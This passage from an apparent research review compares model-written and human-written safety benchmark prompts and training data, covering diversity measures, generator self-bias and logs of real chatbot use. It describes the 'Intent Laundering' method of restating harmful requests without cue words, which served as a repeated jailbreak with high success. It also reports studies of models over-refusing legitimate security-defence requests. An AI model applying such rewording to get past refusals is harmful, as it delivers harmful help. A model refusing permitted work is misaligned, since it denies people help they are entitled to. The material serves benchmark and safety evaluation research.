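| ParaDetox | Llama 3 70B | 0.451 | 293 | 37 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 8B | 0.428 | 320 | 45 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 32B | 0.455 | 367 | 36 |
| ParaDetox | Cogito v1 8B | 0.459 | 310 | 36 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 8B | 0.322 | 353 | 42 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 70B | 0.362 | 326 | 47 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 8B | 0.349 | 363 | 49 |
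| SST-2 | Qwen3 32B | 0.338 | 386 | 40 |
| SST-2 | Cogito v1 8B | 0.334 | 371 | 40 |

Text written by people did best in every comparison. When models rewrote the ParaDetox sentences, the score fell by 0.022 to 0.053, or about 5% to 11% of the human score. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 30%, comes from the reviews, where the source text changed as well as the writer. The score for keeping the meaning also fell there, from 0.634 to between 0.472 and 0.559, and adding abuse to a text that was already negative often changed what it said. In another comparison, described in the paper as a human evaluation, the judge was GPT-4.1, which picked the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the cases that weren't ties.

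Pletenev and colleagues blame a "lexical diversity gap": the generators used fewer distinct insults and repeated a few of them often. The first claim holds in every row of the table, but the gap is often small (386 against 390 in one case) and doesn't track the scores well. All five generators produced more distinct insults from the reviews than from the ParaDetox sentences, yet the models trained on the reviews did much worse. Among the five synthetic ParaDetox sets, the one with the second-smallest vocabulary led to the best score.

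The evidence for overuse is also mixed. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times and its next most common term only 3,297 times. In the human data, the top two counts were 6,080 and 3,328. But the paper gives such counts for only two of the generators. For the other, Llama 3 8B, the most common term made up 41% of the uses of its five most common terms, close to the 42% in the human data and below Qwen's 56%.

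The study therefore shows that synthetic toxic text was worse training data and that it contained fewer distinct insults. It is reasonable to guess that the narrower range of insults made the data worse, but *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) gives a reason for caution, because synthetic text can be varied and still be unlike human text. In experiments on tasks such as story completion, performance fell as the share of model-written training data rose, even when the added data made the training set more diverse.

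Møller and colleagues compared human training data with data generated by GPT-4 and Llama 2 on ten tasks. Human data worked better for detecting offensive language and condescension. Synthetic data helped on tasks with many categories of uneven size, probably because it added examples of the rare ones. This is relevant to benchmarks, which often need prompts about rare harms.

### Repetition and narrow choice of ideas

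Models also repeat themselves when the subject is harmless and they have no reason to refuse. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, took a dataset of people's answers to general questions and writing tasks, and had models of various sizes respond to the same prompts. They measured the overlap of wording with a score called Self-BLEU, which compares each answer with all the others:

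lexical diversity = 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU)

Human answers scored 89.15 and synthetic ones 79.60. The averages given for small, medium and large models range from 80.27 to 82.30, which doesn't fit an overall figure of 79.60, but all are well below the human score. Bigger models did not write more varied text. The synthetic answers were about three times as long on average, which may account for some of the overlap, since long answers have more room for stock phrases.

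Schaffelder and Gatt also measured the growth of vocabulary, using a standard formula known as Heaps' law:

V(n) = K × n^β

V(n) is the number of different words in a text of n words, and K and β are fitted to the data. A smaller β means that vocabulary grows more slowly as the text gets longer. Vocabulary grew much more slowly in synthetic text, whichever model wrote it.

The two kinds of text were nearly equally diverse in meaning, though, at 0.971 for people and 0.951 for models on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because the people and models were answering the same questions. A model that invents harmful requests also has to choose their subjects, so this result is only weak evidence about whether it would cover as many subjects as people do.

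Open-ended tasks are a better guide to how much a model's answers vary. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of over 70 models to each of 100 such tasks. They converted the answers into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same task was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

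Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that these figures exaggerate the problem (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). Two answers to the same task share a topic and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Pairs with clearly different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for this effect.

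Counting ideas, which doesn't require embeddings, also shows that models draw on a narrow range. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have made the same comparison since antiquity, and neither team had a human sample as a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but gave up because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

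In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 102 people and 22 models standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. The models' answers were at least as original as people's when judged one at a time, but they were far more similar to one another than people's answers were. This held when they kept only one model from each of seven developers, and when they used human answers collected before chatbots were common. Telling the models to be more creative helped only slightly.

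These experiments give good reason to suspect that models choose a narrow range of harmful topics, but none of them asked models to write harmful requests. The river example suggests that one obvious scenario might make up most of a category.

### Whether mixing generators adds variety

If different models have different habits, a developer could get more variety by using several. (This might also reduce generator self-bias, the tendency of a model to score better on a benchmark it wrote itself.) The gain depends on how much less alike two models are than two texts from the same model. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of prompts from K generators. Two prompts drawn at random come from the same generator with probability 1/K, so:

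average similarity = (1/K) × s + (1 − 1/K) × c

Here s is the average similarity between texts from the same model, and c is the average similarity between texts from different models. If s is 0.80 and c is 0.76, pooling four generators lowers the overall average from 0.80 to 0.77, and adding more generators of this kind cannot lower it below 0.76.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *One Model Is Not a Crowd* that when texts from different models resemble each other less than texts from the same model do, a mixture of them is more diverse than the models' separate sets of texts are on average. The mixture can still be less diverse than the set from the most diverse model.

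The measured values of c are not encouraging. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models, close to the similarities within a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection also applies to these figures. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that varied instructions made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still converged on similar solutions, mostly digital technology.

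Schaffelder and Gatt also found that other models' text differed from Llama's much less than human text did. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a median perplexity of 1.21 on its own answers, 2.11 on those of other models of similar size and 5.44 on people's. Training Llama on answers from several models narrowed its output less than training it on its own answers. The original model's perplexity on the trained model's output was 1.26 after training on several models' answers, 1.15 after training on its own and 2.41 after training on people's.

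Tripto and colleagues report the best results for mixing. They generated comments on nearly 7,500 YouTube videos with 35 models and compared them with real comments from before chatbots were common. Using several models and assigning each an aspect of the video to write about made the comments more like the human ones, which were still more diverse. In the main experiment, however, the aspects came from the human comments. To do the same, a developer of a safety benchmark would need a collection of real harmful requests. Tripto and colleagues had also removed toxic comments from the human set.

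Adding generators can also make a dataset worse. *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (2026) trained a speech recogniser on a fixed number of synthetic conversations. The error rate rose from 17.87 with the best three generators to 18.27 with the best five, because conversations from weaker generators replaced some from better ones.

### Coverage and the choice of generator

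The most optimistic evidence on harmful text comes from work on activation probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal state to flag, for example, a harmful reply. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had four models write conversations to train probes to recognise harmful replies, high-stakes situations or failures to follow instructions, then tested the probes on 14 separate datasets. The scores are AUROC values, which give the chance that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

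For harmful replies, probes on the main model trained with 80 synthetic conversations scored within a few hundredths of probes trained with 590. Pooling conversations from the four generators made almost no difference, as every combination of generators scored within 0.044 of the others. Across all three tasks, the combination of the probe's target and dataset explained 42% to 45% of the variation in how much training data the probe needed, while the generator explained 3% to 5%.

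Most of that 42% to 45% reflects differences between the three tasks, so it is weaker evidence about harmful replies in particular. Within the harmful and high-stakes datasets, the dataset explained 6% of the variation in data needs and the generator 4%. The dataset explained 45% to 47% of the variation in the level the probes finally reached, and the generator explained close to zero. Individual generators could still be poor choices. With detailed instructions, Llama 3.3 produced probes that scored 0.857 on harmful replies, compared with 0.896 to 0.907 for the other three generators.

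Checkervarty tested coverage by leaving out of the training data the kind of conversation that each test dataset contained. For harmful replies, the remaining kinds partly made up for the missing one, as probes trained on them still achieved 90% of the usual gain with synthetic data and 76% with real data.

These results are compatible with those of Pletenev and colleagues because the tasks differ. A detoxification model has to find and replace particular words, so it performs worse if those words were missing from its training data. A probe uses a large model's internal representation of a text, which may be much the same whichever insult the text contains. Repetitive prompts could badly bias a benchmark's result if a target model's decision to refuse depends on wording. If the decision depends mainly on the meaning of a request, they will waste space in the benchmark but won't bias the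 result much.

The results on one of Checkervarty's four datasets of harmful replies go against the optimistic reading. The harmful examples in this dataset are transcripts of people deliberately trying to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Probes trained on 590 synthetic conversations averaged 0.74 on it, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 on the other three datasets. Probes trained on real conversations from the same source as this dataset reached 0.99 or better.

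Part of this gap may come from how the dataset was built. Its harmful and harmless replies answer different requests, so a probe trained on the real data could succeed by recognising the request. A language model that audited the disputed labels also rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because they described the request and not the reply. Synthetic training worked well (0.93) on another of the four datasets, which includes some transcripts from the same source, but that dataset pairs each harmful reply with a standard refusal, and the two are easy to tell apart.

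Claude Opus 5 read the dataset and wrote new instructions for the generator, which recovered much of the loss. The resulting probes levelled off at 0.87 to 0.92. The generator could evidently write more useful examples when its instructions drew on real ones.

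## Whether the wording and the author of a prompt change the test result

How much the writing habits of generators matter depends on whether target models react to a request's wording or to its meaning. Researchers have tested this by rewording prompts, or by replacing prompts from one source with prompts from another, and comparing the results. The results can differ greatly, but most of these experiments changed several things at once, which makes the cause of the difference hard to identify.

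### Repetition and cue words in AdvBench and HarmBench

The largest reported effect of rewording comes from *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026). Golchin and Wetter first examined AdvBench, which is mostly model-written, and 200 HarmBench requests, which researchers wrote by hand. Both sets rely heavily on *cue words*, openly incriminating words or phrases that make a request easy to recognise as harmful. "Without getting caught" is among the most frequent three-word phrases in the combined text.

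AdvBench is also very repetitive. Golchin and Wetter converted each of its 520 prompts into an embedding and compared every pair. Over 45% of the prompts were near-identical to at least one other at a similarity of 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with about 84% of its prompts unique, compared with 96.5% of a maths sample of the same size.

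The model-written set is therefore far more repetitive than the human-written one, which fits the evidence that models repeat themselves. But this is only one set, written by an early model, and the set's developers could have removed the duplicates. Before running their own tests, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates. This left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, so its effective sample size is evidently much smaller than 520.

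### Failure rates after restating the requests

Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 restate each request without cue words while keeping its harmful aim, and sent both versions to ten target models. They repeated the test on most of StrongREJECT, replacing one of the ten models with its successor.

| Set | Who wrote the originals | Prompts | Mean failure rate, original | Mean failure rate, restated |
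|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Mostly a model | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | People | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | Mixed | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The order of the models changed too. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no harmful answers to the original AdvBench prompts but had the highest failure rate of the ten models, 95.65%, on the restated ones. Calculated from the published rates, the rank correlation between the original and restated prompts is about 0.2 for AdvBench and −0.1 for HarmBench (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Part of this change is noise, because several models scored so close to zero on the original prompts that their order there means little.

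Golchin and Wetter conclude that cue words cause most refusals, and that the benchmarks therefore overestimate safety. But their restated prompts changed both the vocabulary and the context of each request, and no version of the test changed only one. Golchin and Wetter also used the same procedure as an attack, repeating it after each failure, and it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. The rates in the table can therefore be read as the attack's success rates on the first attempt. GPT-4's failure rate on AdvBench also jumped when Zou and colleagues added machine-optimised strings, but that doesn't show that the plain prompts were unrealistic.

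The scoring is also a weakness, because GPT-5.1 both restated the requests and judged the answers, and it followed different rules for the two versions. An answer to an original prompt counted as a failure if it was unsafe, while an answer to a restated prompt faced a stricter test and had to be practical as well. But for restated prompts, the judge was also given a description of the original harmful aim, which may have led it to read harm into vague answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent judging makes failure rates harder to compare.

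However, judging errors probably don't explain most of the increase. Three human experts rated 100 answers, and their majority verdict on safety matched the judge's in 90 cases. One verdict was so common that a judge could have scored well by always giving it. But even if all ten disagreements were false alarms, the increase would still be very large.

A bigger problem is deciding whether the target model did anything wrong. The judge had information about the harmful aim behind each restated request, but the target model had only the request. If the wording no longer reveals the aim, many people who would send such a request may be innocent, and a developer might want the model to help them. Chouldechova and colleagues raised a similar objection to benchmark prompts that contain no clearly forbidden request.

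The results are weak evidence about machine authorship, because failure rates rose almost as much on the human-written HarmBench requests as on AdvBench. HarmBench is an imperfect comparison because it partly follows AdvBench, but its requests show that people also use many cue words.

Golchin and Wetter's argument that the benchmarks are unrealistic depends on their claim that "even minimally capable adversaries rarely use such overt language". They cite older work on computer security and social engineering for the general idea that attackers hide their intentions, but they don't compare the benchmarks with any sample of real prompts. The claim may be true of skilled attackers but not of the much larger number of people who simply type what they want, and settling this would require records of real requests.

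### Whether models react to words or to meaning

Other experiments suggest that trigger words affect refusals but don't account for most of them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sorted existing prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained a trigger word, and found that harmful content was much more strongly associated with refusal than trigger words were (regression coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20).

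In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote to get help defending computer systems against professional attackers in a contest. All the requests were legitimate. Three models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. The two groups of prompts also differed in task, since someone analysing malware is more likely to need those terms than someone reading a log file, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning.

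They also trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse. A classifier that used only whether a prompt contained attack terms or claims of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used embeddings of the whole prompt scored 0.827. Attack terms nearly tripled the risk of refusal, but most refused prompts didn't contain them. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of all prompts contained them, which is consistent with the first classifier's low score.

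Part of the study comes closer to a controlled test of wording. Campbell and colleagues removed one kind of phrase from a group of prompts written by people and kept the tasks the same, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This effect is far smaller than the one Golchin and Wetter report.

Safety training may explain why wording matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful requests used in training and removed the explicitly harmful words. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to the remaining text than the harmless requests it accepted were. A model can apparently learn to associate refusal with the ordinary phrases around a harmful request. A model trained on data that resembles public benchmarks may therefore do better on requests phrased like those in the benchmarks than on the same requests in other words.

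Stock phrases can also raise the failure rate. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) took 2,134 queries from seven benchmarks and removed phrases that specify the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". Nearly all of the 36 models tested failed more often when the phrase was present. This may be partly because the shortened query no longer asks for anything in particular, so a model can answer it harmlessly. Still, the result is evidence against a simple rule that formulaic benchmark prompts make models look safer. Golchin and Wetter count phrases like "step-by-step instructions" as cues that provoke refusals, but this experiment suggests that similar phrases can make refusals less likely.

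### Real posts and their model-written versions

A direct test of authorship would change the writer of a text but keep its meaning the same. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, which tested whether models would carry out ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising, on harmful material. Most of the material was synthetic, so they checked whether this affected the results.

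Chu and colleagues took 200 posts from the forum 4chan that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged as harmful, and had language models without safety training reword them. The software still flagged 184 of the reworded posts. They gave both versions of these 184 posts to nine target models, with nine harmless tasks each, and counted how many tasks produced a harmful answer.

The real and reworded posts gave almost the same results. Averaged over the nine models, the real posts led to harmful answers on 2.61 tasks and the reworded posts on 2.59. The largest difference was 0.096 tasks, for Vicuna (4.101 against 4.005). Five models did slightly worse on the real posts, three did slightly worse on the reworded ones, and one scored the same on both. The nine models ranked in the same order on both versions.

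Chu and colleagues report no significant differences and conclude that synthetic data was appropriate for their experiments. They give no test statistic or margin of error, and a comparison of 184 pairs could miss a modest effect. For a single task with a failure rate of about 30%, the difference between two separate samples of 184 would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way. Matched pairs narrow this margin, but the published figures don't show by how much. An effect close in size to Golchin and Wetter's would have been obvious.

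The design also made the two versions alike in ways that an ordinary synthetic benchmark would not. Chu and colleagues kept the meanings as close as they could and dropped the 16 rewordings that the moderation software no longer flagged. If the models tended to soften harmful text when rewording it, the effect would have shown up mostly in those 16. The same software also judged the target models' answers.

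More importantly, the models in this check reworded prompts on subjects that real people had chosen. In the main dataset, a model invented the harmful questions and wrote the harmful material that answered them. The check supports using a model's wording, but it doesn't show that a model choosing its own subjects would choose the ones people write about.

The harmful text was also supplied as material for a harmless task, not as a request. The researchers wrote the task in each case and varied only the material. A model might be little affected by the style of a passage it has to translate but still be sensitive to the wording of a direct request for help with a crime. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that real requests involving harmful material may differ from theirs in tone, length, context and intent.

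### Whether models do better on their own benchmarks

Authorship could also matter because of who takes the test. Generator self-bias would distort comparisons between models even if the average failure rate were right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measure it in two steps:

relative score = the model's score / the average score of a group of reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own benchmark − relative score on a human-written benchmark

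Dividing by the average adjusts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. A model that scores 5% above the average on a human-written test and 15% above it on its own test has a self-bias of 0.10. Across seven models, Yuan and colleagues found an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

They then estimated the effect of each of three possible causes. To isolate wording, for example, they had a model paraphrase a human-written test and measured how much its relative score improved.

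| Source of the bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

(The parts add up to more than the totals, so they probably overlap. For the choice of questions, another model stood in for human annotators.)

Most of the bias came from the answer key, while the wording and choice of questions had only small effects. A model that gets a question wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and the mistake then counts as correct. A list of harmful requests has no answer key, so this source of bias should largely disappear from a safety benchmark.

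Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, define self-bias by rank instead:

self-bias = the model's rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks

Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. They measured each model's self-bias in rank places. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means that a model does better on its own benchmark. When independent software scored the translations, the self-bias was −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT and −0.093 for Claude. When each model also judged the translations, the self-bias grew to −0.261, −0.294 and −0.550. A shift of half a place is considerable with only three models to rank, and on average each model came first on its own benchmark.

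The bias was much weaker when the models wrote the texts in English. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias partly to repetition, because models write less varied text in languages they know less well. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias. Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended chatbot questions and describe the self-bias there as close to zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.205 in English, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba.

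Neither study's main tests deal with misuse. They measure how well a model solves problems or translates texts, while safety benchmarks usually measure whether it refuses. A model might recognise harmful requests more easily when they are in its own style, which would lower its failure rate, but these studies don't test that. The results on judging are probably the most relevant to safety benchmarks, since a developer may use the same model to write the prompts and judge the responses, as the AIR-Bench team did with GPT-4o.

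Two benchmarks closer to safety offer little clear evidence that models score higher on tests they helped to build. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses models to write tests of whether code is secure. A second version, built with a different set of models, ranked models in nearly the same order (correlation above 0.9), and neither version systematically favored the models that helped to build it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checked whether five families of models had gained from being used to filter its questions. Only two scored higher than the comparison models, and both were already known for strong safety training. Filtering questions may, however, give a model less of an advantage than writing them would.

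### Synthetic questions that produced more errors

One large comparison did find a clear difference between synthetic and human prompts, though it studied programming errors. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models roughly 20,000 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and roughly 20,000 written by a language model, then checked how often the code in the answers referred to software packages that don't exist. Such errors are a security risk because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. The table gives the share of package references that were invented, for two sets of questions from each source.

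| Model | Stack Overflow, set 1 | Synthetic, set 1 | Stack Overflow, set 2 | Synthetic, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.52% | 5.37% | 1.82% | 6.28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.00% | 4.56% | 2.56% | 5.13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03% | 3.79% | 3.46% | 4.19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.67% | 5.37% | 3.04% | 6.15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.68% | 4.97% | 4.15% | 5.70% |
| All models | 2.28% | 4.79% | 3.10% | 5.44% |

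Every model made more errors on the synthetic questions than on the real ones from Stack Overflow, but the increase varied enough to change their ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest error rate on both Stack Overflow sets, but it had the highest rate on one synthetic set and tied for the highest on the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest error rate on the synthetic questions.

Some of this could be an artefact. GPT-5.4-mini refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of all prompts, and the error rates exclude those cases. If it tended to skip the harder Stack Overflow questions, its measured error rate on Stack Overflow questions would be too low. The models may also have seen many of these questions, with their answers, during training.

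The comparison doesn't isolate authorship either, because the synthetic questions may differ from the Stack Overflow questions in subject and difficulty as well as wording. Churilov suggests that the synthetic questions stray further from the models' training data and so expose errors that developers' ordinary questions do not. Churilov also argues that rates measured on Stack Overflow questions alone are lower bounds on the rates in deployment, but that doesn't follow. If developers mostly ask chatbots the kind of question they used to post on Stack Overflow, the Stack Overflow rates may be about right and the synthetic ones too high.

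### Separating wording, topic and authorship

These experiments don't support a single correction for synthetic prompts, such as assuming that they always make models look safer than they are. Wording can change a failure rate a great deal, but the largest increase came from a procedure that also works as an attack, so how much of that increase was due to cue words alone is unknown. The effect of cue words isn't specific to machine-written prompts, because people also put them in benchmarks and a developer can tell a generator to leave them out.

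Authorship by itself seems to matter little when the meaning stays the same. Chu and colleagues found almost no difference between real posts and rewordings, and Yuan and colleagues found that paraphrasing had only a small effect. However, the only evidence on harmful text is a single check on 184 pairs, and it didn't involve harmful requests.

The effect of topic choice is the least understood. It may explain some of the gap that Churilov found, and generators seem to draw on a narrow range of ideas. But none of these studies measured how failure rates change when a model, rather than a real misuser, chooses what harmful thing to ask for.

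An experiment that separated the three would need four sets of harmful requests on the same broad kinds of harm:

- recorded requests from real users
- a model's rewordings of those requests
- requests that a model invents from a list of harms
- requests that people invent from the same list and instructions

Comparing the recorded requests with the rewordings would show the effect of a model's wording. Comparing the rewordings with the model's invented requests would mainly show the effect of the choice of topic, since both are in a model's words. Comparing the model's invented requests with those that people invented would show whether it matters that the author is a machine, and comparing people's invented requests with the recorded ones would show the effect of inventing requests when no machine is involved. Changing only the cue words in the invented requests would test Golchin and Wetter's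 explanation. The judge would have to apply the same rules to every answer without knowing which set the request came from.

None of these teams ran such an experiment, and finding enough real requests would be difficult. Researchers would need about 680 independent requests in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15%. The set of real requests alone would require nearly all of the 735 dangerous requests that Arena drew from its logs.

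## How benchmark prompts compare with recorded user prompts

Several academic teams have published logs of real conversations with chatbots, so researchers can compare benchmark prompts with what people typed. The best known are LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and ToxicChat. All three come from free demonstration sites that required no account, and the conversations date from 2023 and early 2024.

### Who used the logged chatbots

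Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations with 25 models from a site where visitors could chat with one model or compare two. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, paid for public access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and kept the transcripts. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, took a much smaller sample of opening messages to Vicuna, an open chatbot, to test software that detects abuse.

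| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 | 30 March to 12 April 2023 |
| Size | 1,000,000 conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses | 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses | 10,166 opening messages |
| Consent | Terms of use | A consent form, then a second confirmation | A notice on the site |
| What the team took out | Conversations with personal data, as far as it could find them | Names, phone numbers and other personal details | Personal data, nearly all non-English messages, messages under three words |
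| Share flagged as harmful | 5.4% of conversations | 10.46% of user messages | 7.10% of messages |

The shares in the last row aren't comparable. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's moderation tool checked every message, and a conversation counted if the tool flagged any message in it, including the model's own. Zhao and colleagues added a second tool and counted a message if either tool flagged it. OpenAI's tool alone flagged 6.05%. For ToxicChat, four researchers labelled the messages after software had set aside 4,668 as almost certainly harmless.

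Most of the flagged material is sexual. Sexual content appears in 62% of the flagged LMSYS conversations, compared with 39% for harassment, 17% for violence, 7% for hate and 2% for self-harm. Some conversations fall into several categories. In WildChat, sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. The WildChat paper's appendix puts it at 5.93% of messages, which would be 98% of the flagged ones. ToxicChat has no such breakdown, but it labels 1.75% of all messages as jailbreaking (attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules).

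The users were not typical of the public. Zheng and colleagues describe the users of LMSYS-Chat-1M as mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. WildChat's chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and links on Reddit brought in more people. The two large logs also differ from each other. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring them, shows a cluster of users writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

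### Measuring the distance between two sets of texts

To compare thousands of prompts at once, researchers first turn each prompt into a list of numbers, or vector. A method called TF-IDF counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, so two prompts score as similar if they share unusual words. With embeddings, two prompts can score as similar without sharing any words. With either method, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

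sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity of two texts is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The average similarity between two sets of texts is the mean over all pairs with one text from each set.

Averages of this kind have a weakness, which is that a very varied set has a low similarity to everything, including itself. A distance between distributions allows for this. One such distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

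MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

This calculation can use similarity functions other than the cosine. If A and B come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Another distance, the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, treats each set as a collection of points. It projects the points onto lines in many random directions, measures how far one set's points would have to move along each line to match the other's, and averages those distances.

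Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with embeddings. Their average similarity to the LMSYS queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 with TF-IDF and 0.055 with embeddings.

That gap is hard to interpret because Kaur doesn't report how similar the LMSYS queries are to one another. They range from coding to story-writing, so their similarity could also be near 0.055. If so, benchmark prompts resemble typical LMSYS queries about as much as other LMSYS queries do.

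Kaur also calculated both distances between distributions and found that they confirm the separation. But AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, and 0.014 to 0.020 from the LMSYS queries. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant range of attacks and can't be combined to locate real use. Two lists of harmful requests can therefore differ from each other as much as they differ from everyday chat, so the distance is a poor measure of realism.

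Kaur's more basic caution is that both benchmarks could still be close to real attacks. The LMSYS queries represent ordinary use, so a list of attacks should look different. If the 9,089 queries are like the rest of the English log, OpenAI's tool would flag only about 330 of them.

Kaur gives a single similarity figure for the mostly model-written AdvBench and the human-written HarmBench combined, so the comparison also cannot show whether machine authorship matters.

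### What flagged prompts ask for

It would be fairer to compare benchmarks with only the harmful prompts in a log. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, extracted such prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M to study how models phrase their refusals. They kept single-turn English prompts that both OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, had flagged. This left 19,829 prompts, which they describe as "heavily concentrated" in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation.

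They don't publish each category's share of the full pool, but their final sample of 200 prompts shows roughly how uneven it is. They took 10 prompts for each of Llama Guard's 14 categories, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark where possible, and then added 60 from the log, with an overall limit of 25 per category. The published totals imply that 44 of those 60 fell into the same three categories, even with the limit. None of the 60 concerned elections, weapons, intellectual property, non-violent crime or specialised advice. The pool may still contain such prompts, because a random sample of 60 has a more than even chance of missing a category that makes up 1% of the pool.

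Many benchmarks instead have roughly the same number of prompts in each category. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, has between 506 and 562 in each of its 11 categories. Equal numbers make it easier to compare a model's results across categories, but they do not reflect how often each category occurs in real misuse, whether people or language models wrote the prompts.

The mix of flagged prompts in the log also isn't a reliable guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because it depends heavily on the flagging tool. OpenAI's moderation tool had categories for hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none for fraud, hacking or forgery. A polite request for help with a tax scam would probably not have triggered it, in which case Li and colleagues would have dropped the request even if Llama Guard had flagged it.

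*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers, classifies 67% of its safety-related prompts as unlawful activity, 14% as hateful content and 10% as sensitive information (such as personal data and defamation). Harmful sexual content makes up the other 9%, compared with 62% or 89% of the flagged material in the public logs. OpenAI may have selected its prompts by subject or difficulty, so these figures can't be read as shares of its traffic. Weighting a benchmark by the frequencies in one source rather than the other would still give a very different overall failure rate.

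Repetition further distorts the public logs. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) audited 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that 37.4% of flagged messages repeated an earlier one word for word. Messages flagged for harassment or hate often used a template asking the model to say something toxic as a member of a named group, or requested racist jokes and stories. Zheng and colleagues had already noticed clusters of near-identical messages and suspected that some users had submitted them in batches with scripts. A few such users can noticeably change which kinds of misuse appear common in a log.

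### Length, context and turns

Benchmark prompts tend to be short. The table gives average lengths in tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model processes. The first two figures come from *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), and the others come from the papers on the two logs.

| Prompts | Who wrote them | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | Researchers | 17.9 |
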